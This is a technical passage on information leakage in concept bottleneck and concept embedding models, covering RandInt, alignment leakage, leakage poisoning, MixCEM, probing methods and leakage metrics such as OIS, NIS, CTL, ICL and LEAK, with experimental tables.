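This helps because the mixing formula scales the label loss's effect on $\mathbf{c}^+$ by $\hat{c}$ and its effect on $\mathbf{c}^-$ by $1-\hat{c}$. Suppose a bird's wings are black but the score is 0.1. Without RandInt, $\mathbf{c}^+$ receives a tenth of the training signal and $\mathbf{c}^-$ receives the rest, even though a user's correction would select $\mathbf{c}^+$. When RandInt sets the score to 1, $\mathbf{c}^+$ receives the whole signal. RandInt also trains the head on the kind of bottleneck that user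 corrections produce.

Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an approximate way of minimising the label loss when all concepts are set to their true values. In his experiments on CUB-Incomplete, a CEM trained without it did not become more accurate as he corrected more concepts. In the original experiments, raising $p_{\text{int}}$ reduced accuracy slightly when no concepts were corrected, and the benefit to interventions levelled off at around $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$.

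The same method did little for other designs. It improved ordinary CBMs slightly on CUB and made them worse on CelebA. An ordinary CBM represents each concept with one number, so replacing that number with the true value also erases any other information it carried, and the head may learn to rely less on that concept. In a CEM, the extra information remains after the correction, and training can adapt the selected vector to make better use of it.

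RandInt therefore rewards a CEM for predicting the right label after a correction, whether or not the model bases that label on the corrected concept.

### What the accuracy depends on

The designers argue that hybrid CBMs let information flow outside the concepts, whereas in a CEM all of it flows through vectors trained to represent concepts. Parisini and colleagues reply that the concept loss applies only to the scores. As long as the scoring layer can predict the concept correctly from the two vectors, they can contain any amount of other information, which the head also receives.

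To test what drives accuracy, they trained CEMs on several datasets with different values of $p_{\text{int}}$ and of the concept weight $\lambda$. They estimated how much each mixed vector reduces uncertainty about the label, and averaged this over the concepts. Models whose vectors carried more information about the label had higher label accuracy. Concept accuracy was not correlated with label information or label accuracy.

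Part of this result is unsurprising, because a head can only predict well if its inputs contain information about the label. The lack of any link with concept accuracy is more informative, since a model that based its predictions on its concepts should generally predict better when it recognises them better. Parisini and colleagues also point to the original CUB experiments, where removing up to 90% of the concepts hardly changed a CEM's accuracy. Together with the arrow task, this is good evidence that much of CEMs' accuracy comes from information other than the labelled concepts.

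The vectors also carried information about each other's concepts. In plots of the vectors for a single concept, the points clustered by label and by the values of other concepts. A larger $\lambda$ usually reduces this kind of leakage in an ordinary CBM. In CEMs, raising $\lambda$ or $p_{\text{int}}$ reduced it in the scores but increased it in the vectors, which the head uses, so someone who checked only the scores would have concluded that leakage was falling.

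Some of that increase may be legitimate. If black wings and hooked bills often occur together, a vector that represents wings more accurately will also say more about bills. The measure used for the vectors does not subtract what the true concepts share, because estimates of mutual information have different biases for vectors and for single numbers. (The scores that do make this subtraction come up with the other ways of measuring leakage.)

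### Alignment leakage

RandInt can also encourage a form of task leakage that Parisini and colleagues call alignment leakage, in which the aligned vector carries more information about the label than the unaligned one does. The aligned vector is the one that a correct intervention selects, which is $\mathbf{c}^+$ for a bird with black wings and $\mathbf{c}^-$ for a bird with pale wings.

An extreme case shows how this could arise. Species A and B have black wings, and C and D have pale wings. For A and B, the encoder puts the species' identity in $\mathbf{c}^+$ and leaves $\mathbf{c}^-$ blank, and for C and D it does the reverse. If the wing score for a bird of species A is 0.5, the mixed vector contains the species' identity at half strength. When a user corrects the score to 1, the prediction improves, mainly because the correction strengthens species information that the encoder had already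 taken from the photograph, and not because it tells the model about the wings. A wrong correction, to 0, would select the blank vector and make the prediction worse, just as it would in a model that really based its prediction on wing colour.

To measure the effect, write $J$ for the share of the label's entropy that a set of vectors accounts for, averaged over the concepts. The alignment score is

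$$\left[J(\mathbf{c}^+_{\text{aligned}}) - J(\mathbf{c}^+_{\text{unaligned}})\right] + \left[J(\mathbf{c}^-_{\text{aligned}}) - J(\mathbf{c}^-_{\text{unaligned}})\right].$$

The score lies between −2 and 2, and zero means that alignment makes no difference. Parisini and colleagues found scores clearly different from zero on CUB and on a small artificial dataset with three concepts, but not on two sets of artificial images or on photographs of skin lesions. The effect was stronger at high values of $\lambda$ and $p_{\text{int}}$, which fits the idea that training with interventions causes it. They suggest that similar mechanisms may help explain why CEMs trained with RandInt respond so well to interventions, but alignment leakage cannot be the whole explanation if it is absent from three of the five datasets.

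### Why good interventions do not show low leakage

In an ordinary CBM, a drop in accuracy after correct interventions is a sign of leakage. A CEM can leak without this drop, for two reasons. If both of a concept's vectors identify the species, switching between them loses no information about it. If there is alignment leakage, switching to the correct vector adds label information, so accuracy rises.

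Parisini and colleagues checked this by correcting every concept and comparing the model's accuracy with that of a head trained only on the true concepts. A shortfall indicates leakage in CBMs, but CEMs with severe leakage could show no shortfall.

Good intervention results show that a user's corrections are likely to improve predictions on similar data, and for some purposes that is enough. Espinosa Zarlenga bases his defence of benign leakage partly on such results. But these results can't show that the prediction depends on the concepts, or that corrections will keep working when the data changes.

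### Leakage poisoning

Corrections should be especially valuable when an image is unlike the training data. A noisy x-ray may confuse a network, but a radiologist can still see the bone spur and enter it. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested this with "salt and pepper" noise, which sets randomly chosen colour values in an image to their minimum or maximum. They changed at most 10% of the values and then corrected the concepts as usual.

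For an ordinary CBM with a probability for each concept, correcting every concept gave the same accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones. The bottleneck then contains only the true values, so nothing from the noisy image reaches the head. The CEM remained much less accurate on noisy images even with every concept corrected. This problem is called leakage poisoning.

It happens because both concept vectors, $\mathbf{c}^+$ and $\mathbf{c}^-$, depend on the image's features, so noise in the image changes them too. A correction still selects the right vector, but that vector may be unlike any that the head received in training. In the example where the mixed vector is $(\hat{c}, s)$, noise might change $s$ from 1 to −3 for a migrating bird, and no correction to $\hat{c}$ can undo that. In a plot of the CEM's bottlenecks, those from noisy and clean images formed distinct groups, which stayed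 distinct even after all the concepts were corrected.

Leakage that looks harmless on ordinary test images can therefore cause serious problems on unfamiliar ones. Hybrid CBMs and other models with residual channels have the same weakness.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for any model that accepts corrections. Once a user has entered some true concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those values. If it does worse, the user would be better off ignoring the image and predicting the label from the corrected concepts. The researchers estimated the best classifier's accuracy by training a separate network on true concepts, with some values hidden at random.

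### MixCEM

Their remedy, the Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model (MixCEM), separates the part of each vector that is the same for every image from the part that depends on the image. Each concept has two fixed vectors, $\bar{\mathbf{c}}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}^-$, which the model learns once during training. It also has two residual vectors, $\mathbf{r}^+(x)$ and $\mathbf{r}^-(x)$, which the model computes for each image. The vector for "present" is

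$$\mathbf{c}^+ = \bar{\mathbf{c}}^+ + \left(1 - H(\hat{c})\right)\mathbf{r}^+(x),$$

and the vector for "absent" has the same form. Here $H(\hat{c})$ is the entropy of the concept score in bits. It is 1 when the score is 0.5 and 0 when the score is 0 or 1. With a score of 0.99, the model keeps 92% of the residual vector. With 0.9 it keeps 53%, and with 0.5 it keeps nothing. The CEM's concept scores were much less certain on noisy images, so uncertainty can serve as a signal that the residual vectors are no longer reliable.

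Networks are often too confident, which would let the residual through when it should be blocked. MixCEM therefore usually recalibrates the scores on validation images after training, so that they better reflect how often the model is right.

The training loss also includes the label loss of a prediction that uses only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. This trains the fixed vectors to carry as much information about the label as they can, so the head still has useful input when the residual is removed. Training also uses RandInt and drops residual vectors at random. At test time, the model averages 50 predictions, each with a different random set of residual vectors removed.

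On ordinary images, MixCEM was about as accurate as a CEM on CUB-Incomplete (74.5% against 74.4%) and slightly less accurate on AwA2-Incomplete (88.7% against 90.1%). The differences were much larger on altered images:

- On noisy AwA2-Incomplete images, correcting all nine concepts raised MixCEM's accuracy from about 17% to about 84%. Its accuracy after corrections was up to 48 points higher than a CEM's, and up to 41 points higher than that of IntCEM, a version of CEM with a training loss designed for interventions.
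- When the images had only a quarter of their original size and every concept was correct, MixCEM was up to 20 points more accurate than either.
- In a task that involved adding handwritten digits, the test images contained photographed house numbers instead. With every concept corrected, MixCEM's AUC was about 31 points higher than a CEM's and 7 points higher than IntCEM's.

MixCEM helps on noisy images mainly by making corrections work, and does far less to make the network itself robust to noise. On CUB-Incomplete, with noise in 5% of the colour values and no corrections, MixCEM was right only 29.7% of the time and the CEM 24.1%.

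Among the models that compensate for missing concepts, only MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and, over part of the range, on CelebA. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute both shortfalls to unreliable concept labels. On AwA2-Incomplete, MixCEM exceeded the standard after all the corrections, so some useful information beyond the concepts remained despite the noise.

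One of their control experiments supports the warning about intervention tests by showing that a model can respond well to corrected concepts without having been trained to recognise them. They trained MixCEM on a quarter of the CUB-Incomplete training data with the concept loss switched off, so no term in the loss directly rewarded accurate concept scores. Correcting the concepts still raised label accuracy substantially, because the extra loss term had trained the head to predict labels from the true concept values.

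MixCEM limits leakage when the encoder is uncertain but leaves most of it in place otherwise. If an unfamiliar image produced confident but wrong scores, the residual vectors would still get through. On TravelingBirds, where the usual backgrounds change between training and testing, MixCEM did better than the alternatives with the incomplete concept set, both with and without corrections. With the complete set and no corrections, ordinary and hybrid CBMs were more accurate than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also warn that when an image is so degraded that even an expert can't recognise a concept, nobody can correct that concept, and MixCEM may not block all of the harmful information.

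## Measuring the extra information in concept representations

Researchers usually look for extra information in a concept score by training a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some quantity from the score. If a probe can predict the species from the wing score, the score must contain information about the species. But this doesn't show that the label head uses the information, and some of a powerful probe's success may come from its own learning.

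### What a probe can show

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors that ELMo, an early language model, computes for the words of a sentence. They also devised a control task in which each word has a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

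| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the largest one does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

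*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a controlled baseline but objects to using the control task as one. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same random tag. The task therefore rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble real language. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

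A model may not use information that a probe can find in its representations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing information from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from BERT's vectors, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words, which it had done with about 94% accuracy before the removal.

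| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Most common answer | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

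A probe could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words just as well after Elazar and colleagues removed this information. In this test, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When they masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so it can miss information that the model uses nonlinearly.

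*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between the information a probe can decode and the information that affects a model's behaviour. It splits the model's activations into features, then ranks them twice, once by their weight in the probe and once by their effect on the model's output. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed the output much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked highly only by probe weight.

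An intervention in an ordinary CBM is similar to amnesic probing in that it removes everything from the score except the true value of the concept.

### Using the true concepts as a baseline

Wing colour provides information about the species, so a probe that predicts the species from the wing score may be using only that information. The right baseline for leakage is therefore a probe that receives the true wing labels, rather than random tags.

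The result then depends on which labels are treated as true. Saralajew and colleagues used CUB's per-image annotations. Compared with these, their small-patch network's scores contain little extra information about the species, while an ordinary network's scores contain a great deal. Neither network would show any excess if the species-level labels were used instead.

There are also two ways to use a baseline. One is to subtract its information from that of the representation. The other is to ask what the representation adds once the baseline is known. The chain rule for mutual information connects them:

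$$I(Y;\hat C) - I(Y;C) = I(Y;\hat C \mid C) - I(Y;C \mid \hat C).$$

The difference on the left therefore equals the information the score adds to the true concept minus the information in the true concept that the score lacks. Suppose the "wing" score in the four-species example records the shape of the bill instead. The score and the true wing concept each carry 1 bit about the species, so the difference is 0. But someone who already knew the wing colour would learn 1 further bit from the score, so $I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = 1$.

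*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) turned the second approach into a practical test by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together, then comparing the two. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, subtraction suggested that later layers lose information about parts of speech. Conditioning showed that they lose only the information available from the word itself and keep what depends on context.

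They also recommend measuring usable information, which is the information a chosen type of probe can extract. Mutual information ignores how hard the extraction is, so an encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does. Similarly, mutual information includes the whole hidden bit in the migration example, even though a head with a single cutoff can't use all of it. A probe meant to estimate what a model could exploit should therefore be about as flexible as the model's own label head.

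### Accuracy gaps and conditional information

The simplest measure of leakage is the difference in label accuracy between a head that receives soft scores and one that receives rounded scores. In the experiment by Lockhart and colleagues with four clusters of points, the difference was $85.6 - 49.5 = 36.1$ points. But rounding also removes genuine uncertainty about a concept, so the difference does not reflect only hidden information.

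*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead compares the model with the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{model}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}},\, 0).$$

In the migration example this is $100 - 50 = 50$ points. A positive value is strong evidence that information from outside the concepts reached the prediction, but a value of zero doesn't rule out leakage. If the concepts determine the label, the best predictor is always right and no model can exceed it. A model can also leak and still fall short of the best predictor because it recognises the concepts badly.

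Conditional information measures the same excess in bits. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

$$I(Y;\hat C \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat C, C),$$

where $C$ and $\hat C$ now stand for all the concepts together. They estimate it with a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. First they build a tree from the true concepts alone. Then they let soft scores split its final groups further, without allowing smaller groups than before. The fall in entropy from each new split is the leakage attributed to that score.

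For example, the tree might put all the black-winged birds in one group. If half of them migrate, the group's entropy is 1 bit. Splitting the group at a score of 0.85 separates the birds that score 0.9 from those that score 0.8 and reduces the entropy to 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. This method shows which inputs the leakage affects, but a small gain could be due to chance because a soft score offers many possible cutoffs.

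### The Oracle and Niche Impurity Scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, proposed two scores for information about other concepts. For the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), they train a nonlinear probe to predict each true concept $j$ from each representation $i$, and put its AUC in a table $\pi(\hat C, C)$. A second table, $\pi(C, C)$, shows how well the true concepts predict each other. With $k$ concepts, the score is

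$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\bigl\lVert \pi(\hat C, C) - \pi(C, C) \bigr\rVert_F ,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose that the wing score identifies all four species and the bill score is clean. The wing score then predicts the bill with an AUC of 1, while the true wing concept manages only 0.5. The other three entries agree, so the OIS is $\tfrac22 \cdot 0.5 = 0.5$.

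Because the OIS squares the differences, missing information raises it too, so a concept score that predicts its own concept badly looks impure even if it leaks nothing. The OIS also doesn't use the label. In the migration example, the only concept predicts itself perfectly, so the OIS is 0 despite one bit of task leakage.

The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) looks for information spread over several scores. For each concept, it sets aside the scores whose correlation with that concept is above a threshold $\beta$, and measures how well a classifier can predict the concept from the rest. With $\mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)$ as the AUC for concept $i$,

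$$\mathrm{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta .$$

A value of 0.5 means that the remaining scores reveal nothing, and 1 means that they predict every concept perfectly.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the OIS and NIS on artificial representations of five weakly correlated concepts. In the pure version, each concept was represented by a random number between 0.95 and 1 if it was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure version, they divided each range into 16 bands and used the choice of band to encode the values of the other four concepts. The OIS rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the NIS from 66.3% to 72.4%, while several older measures barely changed.

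The OIS detected the difference but greatly understated it. The concepts had correlations of 0.25 before conversion to yes-or-no values, so one true concept predicts another with an AUC of about 0.58. Probes that decoded every band would have an AUC of 1, which would make the OIS about 75%. The actual probes evidently decoded only part of the information.

On images of simple shapes, OIS and NIS also revealed a problem that concept accuracy had missed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained one CBM on ordinary images and another on images whose background colour usually matched the label. On ordinary test images, both recognised the concepts well, but the second predicted labels much less accurately and had higher OIS and NIS. Its concept scores apparently also encoded the background colour.

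Parisini and colleagues found serious faults in both scores, though *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses them to report leakage. The OIS was well above zero for hard CBMs, sometimes as high as for models with substantial leakage. It also varied so much between repeated measurements that it often couldn't be used to tell two models apart. Computing it requires a separate probe for every ordered pair of concepts, which means 12,432 probes for CUB's 112 concepts.

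The NIS was high even for hard CBMs, and in the pairs of models compared, it tended to be higher for the one that leaked less. Its definition suggests one reason. Take a concept that is present half the time and a rounded score that is right 90% of the time. Their correlation is 0.8, so for thresholds above 0.8 the concept's own score stays among "the rest" and predicts the concept with an AUC of 0.9. Even if no other score is informative, the NIS is $0.8 \cdot 0.5 + 0.2 \cdot 0.9 = 0.58$. The 0.08 above the chance level of 0.5 comes from ordinary prediction errors, not from leakage.

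### The concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues replace these probes with direct estimates of mutual information. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is the extra information that a concept score carries about the label, as a share of the label's entropy:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{\bigl[\,I(Y;\hat C_i) - I(Y;C_i)\,\bigr]_+}{H(Y)} .$$

The subscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero.

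In the migration example, the four-valued score carries 1 bit about the label, the true concept carries none, and the label's entropy is 1 bit. CTL is therefore $(1-0)/1 = 1$, its highest possible value.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares how much two concept scores share with how much the true concepts share. Write $R(A,B) = I(A;B)/\sqrt{H(A)H(B)}$ for the information that two variables share, relative to their entropies. Then

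$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \bigl[\,R(\hat C_i,\hat C_j) - R(C_i,C_j)\,\bigr]_+ .$$

Both measures are averaged over the concepts or pairs of concepts. Unlike the definition of interconcept leakage given earlier, ICL compares two learned scores instead of a learned score and a true concept. It can therefore rise if both learned scores contain information unrelated to either concept, such as the brightness of the background.

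The next table compares the measures on three small examples. The first is the migration example. In the other two, the concepts are wings and bill, the label is the species, and the bill score is always correct. The wing score identifies all four species in one of these two examples and records only the bill in the other.

| Measure | Migration | Wing score identifies the species | Wing score records the bill |
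|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above the best predictor | 50 points | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional information, all concepts | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| OIS | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| CTL, average | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ICL | – | 0.71 | 1 |

The first two measures are 0 in the last two columns because the true concepts already determine the species. ICL detects the extra information in the score that records the bill. CTL misses it because the subtraction cancels the information the score adds against the information it lacks.

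CTL can also miss information that is only available from a combination of scores. Suppose two scores each contain a hidden random bit, and the label is 1 when the bits differ. Neither score predicts the label alone, so both have a CTL of 0, but together they determine it. Averaging CTL across concepts can also hide leakage in a single concept. If one of CUB's 112 scores had a CTL of 1 and the rest had 0, the average would be 0.009, so it is worth checking each concept's value.

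Parisini and colleagues count one model as leakier than another only if at least one of its two scores is clearly higher and neither is clearly lower. If one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower, their rule doesn't rank the models.

### Testing the scores against interventions

To check the scores, Parisini and colleagues needed a separate sign of leakage. They used the shortfall that remains after full intervention, compared with a head trained on true concepts:

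$$S_{\text{int}} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reference}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after full intervention}} .$$

The reference head has the same form as the model's own head, so the comparison accounts for heads that are too simple for the task. A large $S_{\text{int}}$ means the model's head relied on something the true concepts don't contain. This benchmark is unsuitable for concept embedding models because alignment leakage can hide the loss in them.

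They first chose pairs of models that looked almost identical by the usual standards. The three datasets were a table of numbers and two sets of computer-generated images of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | $S_{\text{int}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Probabilities, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| Tabular | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
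| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 5$ | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

Both 3dshapes models predicted the concepts and labels perfectly. Yet when given the true concepts, one stayed at 100% label accuracy and the other fell to about 33%. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, while the OIS was too variable to do so. For hard CBMs, neither CTL nor ICL differed significantly from zero.

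They then trained many models with probabilities or logits and different values of $\lambda$, and calculated how strongly each score correlated with $S_{\text{int}}$.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly correlated concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular, strongly correlated concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, uncorrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, correlated concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
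| 3dshapes, uncorrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, correlated concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL has a higher correlation than the OIS on every dataset, ranging from 0.49 to 0.84 against −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS. Parisini and colleagues say the same of ICL, but in their results its correlation is slightly lower than the OIS's on three of the eight datasets.

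Of the scores for ordinary CBMs, CTL has the best support from these results, but it does not precisely predict the effect of an intervention. On the skin lesions, a correlation of 0.49 means that CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in $S_{\text{int}}$. Part of each correlation may also come from the wide range of $\lambda$ values used, since lower values tend to increase both leakage and the loss under intervention.

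### What causes leakage

With these scores, Parisini and colleagues measured how four features of a model's design affect leakage.

Weak concept supervision had the clearest effect. Raising $\lambda$ lowered leakage at first, but leakage then levelled off above zero, which fits the earlier calculation that it can be advantageous even when $\lambda$ is large. On the tabular data, with $\lambda$ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of five training runs reached 90% label accuracy. On 3dshapes, very high values made leakage rise again in models with probabilities. The best $\lambda$ is therefore an intermediate value that differs between models.

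A second cause of leakage is concept scores that can express more than the concept labels. Models that used logits had a higher minimum level of leakage than models that used probabilities, and raising $\lambda$ reduced their leakage less. When $\lambda$ was low, both kinds of model leaked about equally.

Missing concepts also increased leakage. Heads trained on the true values of the reduced concept sets reached 66% to 84% label accuracy, compared with almost 100% for the full sets. The trained models kept nearly all their label accuracy at low $\lambda$ by leaking, but lost some of it at high $\lambda$.

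An unsuitable label head had a similar effect. When the label was a nonlinear function of the concepts, linear heads given the true concepts reached only 69% to 86%, and strong concept supervision usually couldn't prevent the extra leakage.

Missing concepts and an unsuitable head are hard to tell apart because both lower accuracy and raise the leakage scores. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several heads on the true concepts, starting with a linear one, before building the model. If only the more flexible heads do well, the linear head was unsuitable. If even very flexible heads do badly, the concepts probably leave out something the label depends on.

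### Why the estimates can go wrong

All of these quantities have to be estimated from a limited number of examples. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate conditional information with two classifiers. One, $q_b$, predicts the label from the true concepts, and the other, $q_a$, also receives the concept scores. Over $N$ test examples, the estimate is

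$$\frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 \frac{q_a(y_n \mid \hat c_n, c_n)}{q_b(y_n \mid c_n)} .$$

This estimate can be negative, even though true conditional information never is, because the second classifier has more inputs and can learn patterns that don't hold for new examples. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.45 where the first gives 0.50, that example contributes $\log_2 0.9 \approx -0.15$ bits. A poor first classifier has the opposite effect and makes leakage look larger than it is.

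Makonnen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 50 or 200 concepts and up to 10,000 examples. Some of the input features determined the true concepts, and the rest leaked into the scores. When they moved features from the second group to the first, the estimate fell in nearly all settings, as it should. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most reliable classifier. Random forests, which also combine decision trees, often gave negative estimates, and sometimes their estimates barely changed with the amount of leakage.

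In a preliminary test on trained CBMs, the estimates also fell as $\lambda$ rose. This supports using the method to compare models, but the tests checked only whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether their size in bits was correct.

The subtraction in CTL and ICL is unreliable for concept embeddings, which are vectors. Parisini and colleagues estimate mutual information from the distances between each data point and its nearest neighbours, and the bias of such estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Probes and classifiers accept vectors of any length, but their results depend on how well they learn.

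A score at or near zero does not necessarily mean that a model uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.05 for an ordinary CBM and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, but only 0.002 for a model that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version of ICL that divides both terms by the entropies of the learned scores, which changes the result whenever the true concepts share information.

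### When a model supplies the concept labels

Many recent CBMs take their concept labels from vision-language models because human labels are expensive. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects leakage, using three datasets that also have reliable labels as a baseline.

Their measure, LEAK, sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, starting with the weakest. One linear classifier predicts the label from the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts, and another predicts it from the model's scores for the same concepts. If $F_{\text{true}}(\ell)$ and $F_{\text{model}}(\ell)$ are their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, then

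$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\bigl(F_{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_{\text{true}}(\ell),\, 0\bigr)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \bigl(1 - F_{\text{true}}(\ell)\bigr)} .$$

Concepts with little relevance to the label shouldn't predict it well. If the model's scores for those concepts do, the scores probably contain other information. LEAK is 0 if the model's scores never predict the label better than the true concepts do, and 1 if they always allow perfect predictions.

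The label in Shapes3d was whether the image shows a red pill-shaped object. In CelebA it was the celebrity's recorded gender, and in CUB it was the bird's species. Each cell gives the model's F1 score for the label, followed by LEAK.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | Dataset | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
| Simple baseline | LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |
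| LaBo | CLIP | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | CLIP | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |

The most striking case is the label-free CBM on Shapes3d, which predicted the label almost perfectly even though CLIP's annotations matched the true concepts poorly, with average precision and recall of about 30%. The model's concept scores evidently contained the information needed to predict the label, but the concept names did not describe that information correctly.

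On CelebA, all the models with machine-made labels leaked more than the ordinary CBM, though LaBo leaked only barely more. LaBo leaked a little in every concept, while the ordinary CBM leaked mainly through a few, such as "big lips" and "bald". Even when the classifiers received all 39 concepts, every model's scores predicted gender better than the true concepts did, so some of the information came from outside the concept list.

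On CUB, the ordinary CBM had the highest LEAK, but this doesn't show that machine-made labels gave cleaner concepts, because a low LEAK can also mean that the scores contain little useful information. CLIP's annotations were poor on CUB too, and LaBo predicted the species badly. As the test includes more of CUB's concepts, their true values also identify the species better, so the model's scores can add little information.

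LEAK also misses information that a linear classifier can't extract. Debole and colleagues note that one concept can be mixed into another nonlinearly without raising LEAK, although a model with a more flexible head could use that information.

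## Measuring how far predictions depend on the residual channel

CTL and ICL, the scores for task and interconcept leakage, compare a model's concept scores with the true concepts and labels. They don't measure how the model uses its concept scores to predict the label. Two models with identical concept scores therefore get the same CTL and ICL, even if one of them predicts the label entirely through a residual channel.

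### A bypass that leakage scores miss

The energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) shows how this can happen. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed it so that correcting one concept, such as "yellow breast", also updates related ones, such as "yellow belly". The model gives every combination of image $x$, concepts $c$ and label $y$ an energy, which is lower when the three fit together better:

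$$E(x,c,y) = E_{\text{class}}(x,y) + \lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c) + \lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y).$$

To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. The last energy term links the concepts to the label, but the first term links the image directly to the label and so acts as a residual channel.

*Measuring What Matters* tested the ECBM on computer-generated pictures of robots. The researchers control the rule that makes each robot a "Glorp" or a "Drent", based on features such as the shape of its head and feet. The table gives the leakage scores of four models trained on 12 concepts. ProbCBM represents each concept with a probability distribution over vectors.

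| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The scores come from one training run per model, so the order of the first three could easily change in another run. The ECBM, mentioned earlier, predicts the label from the image, so it didn't need extra information about the label in its concept scores.

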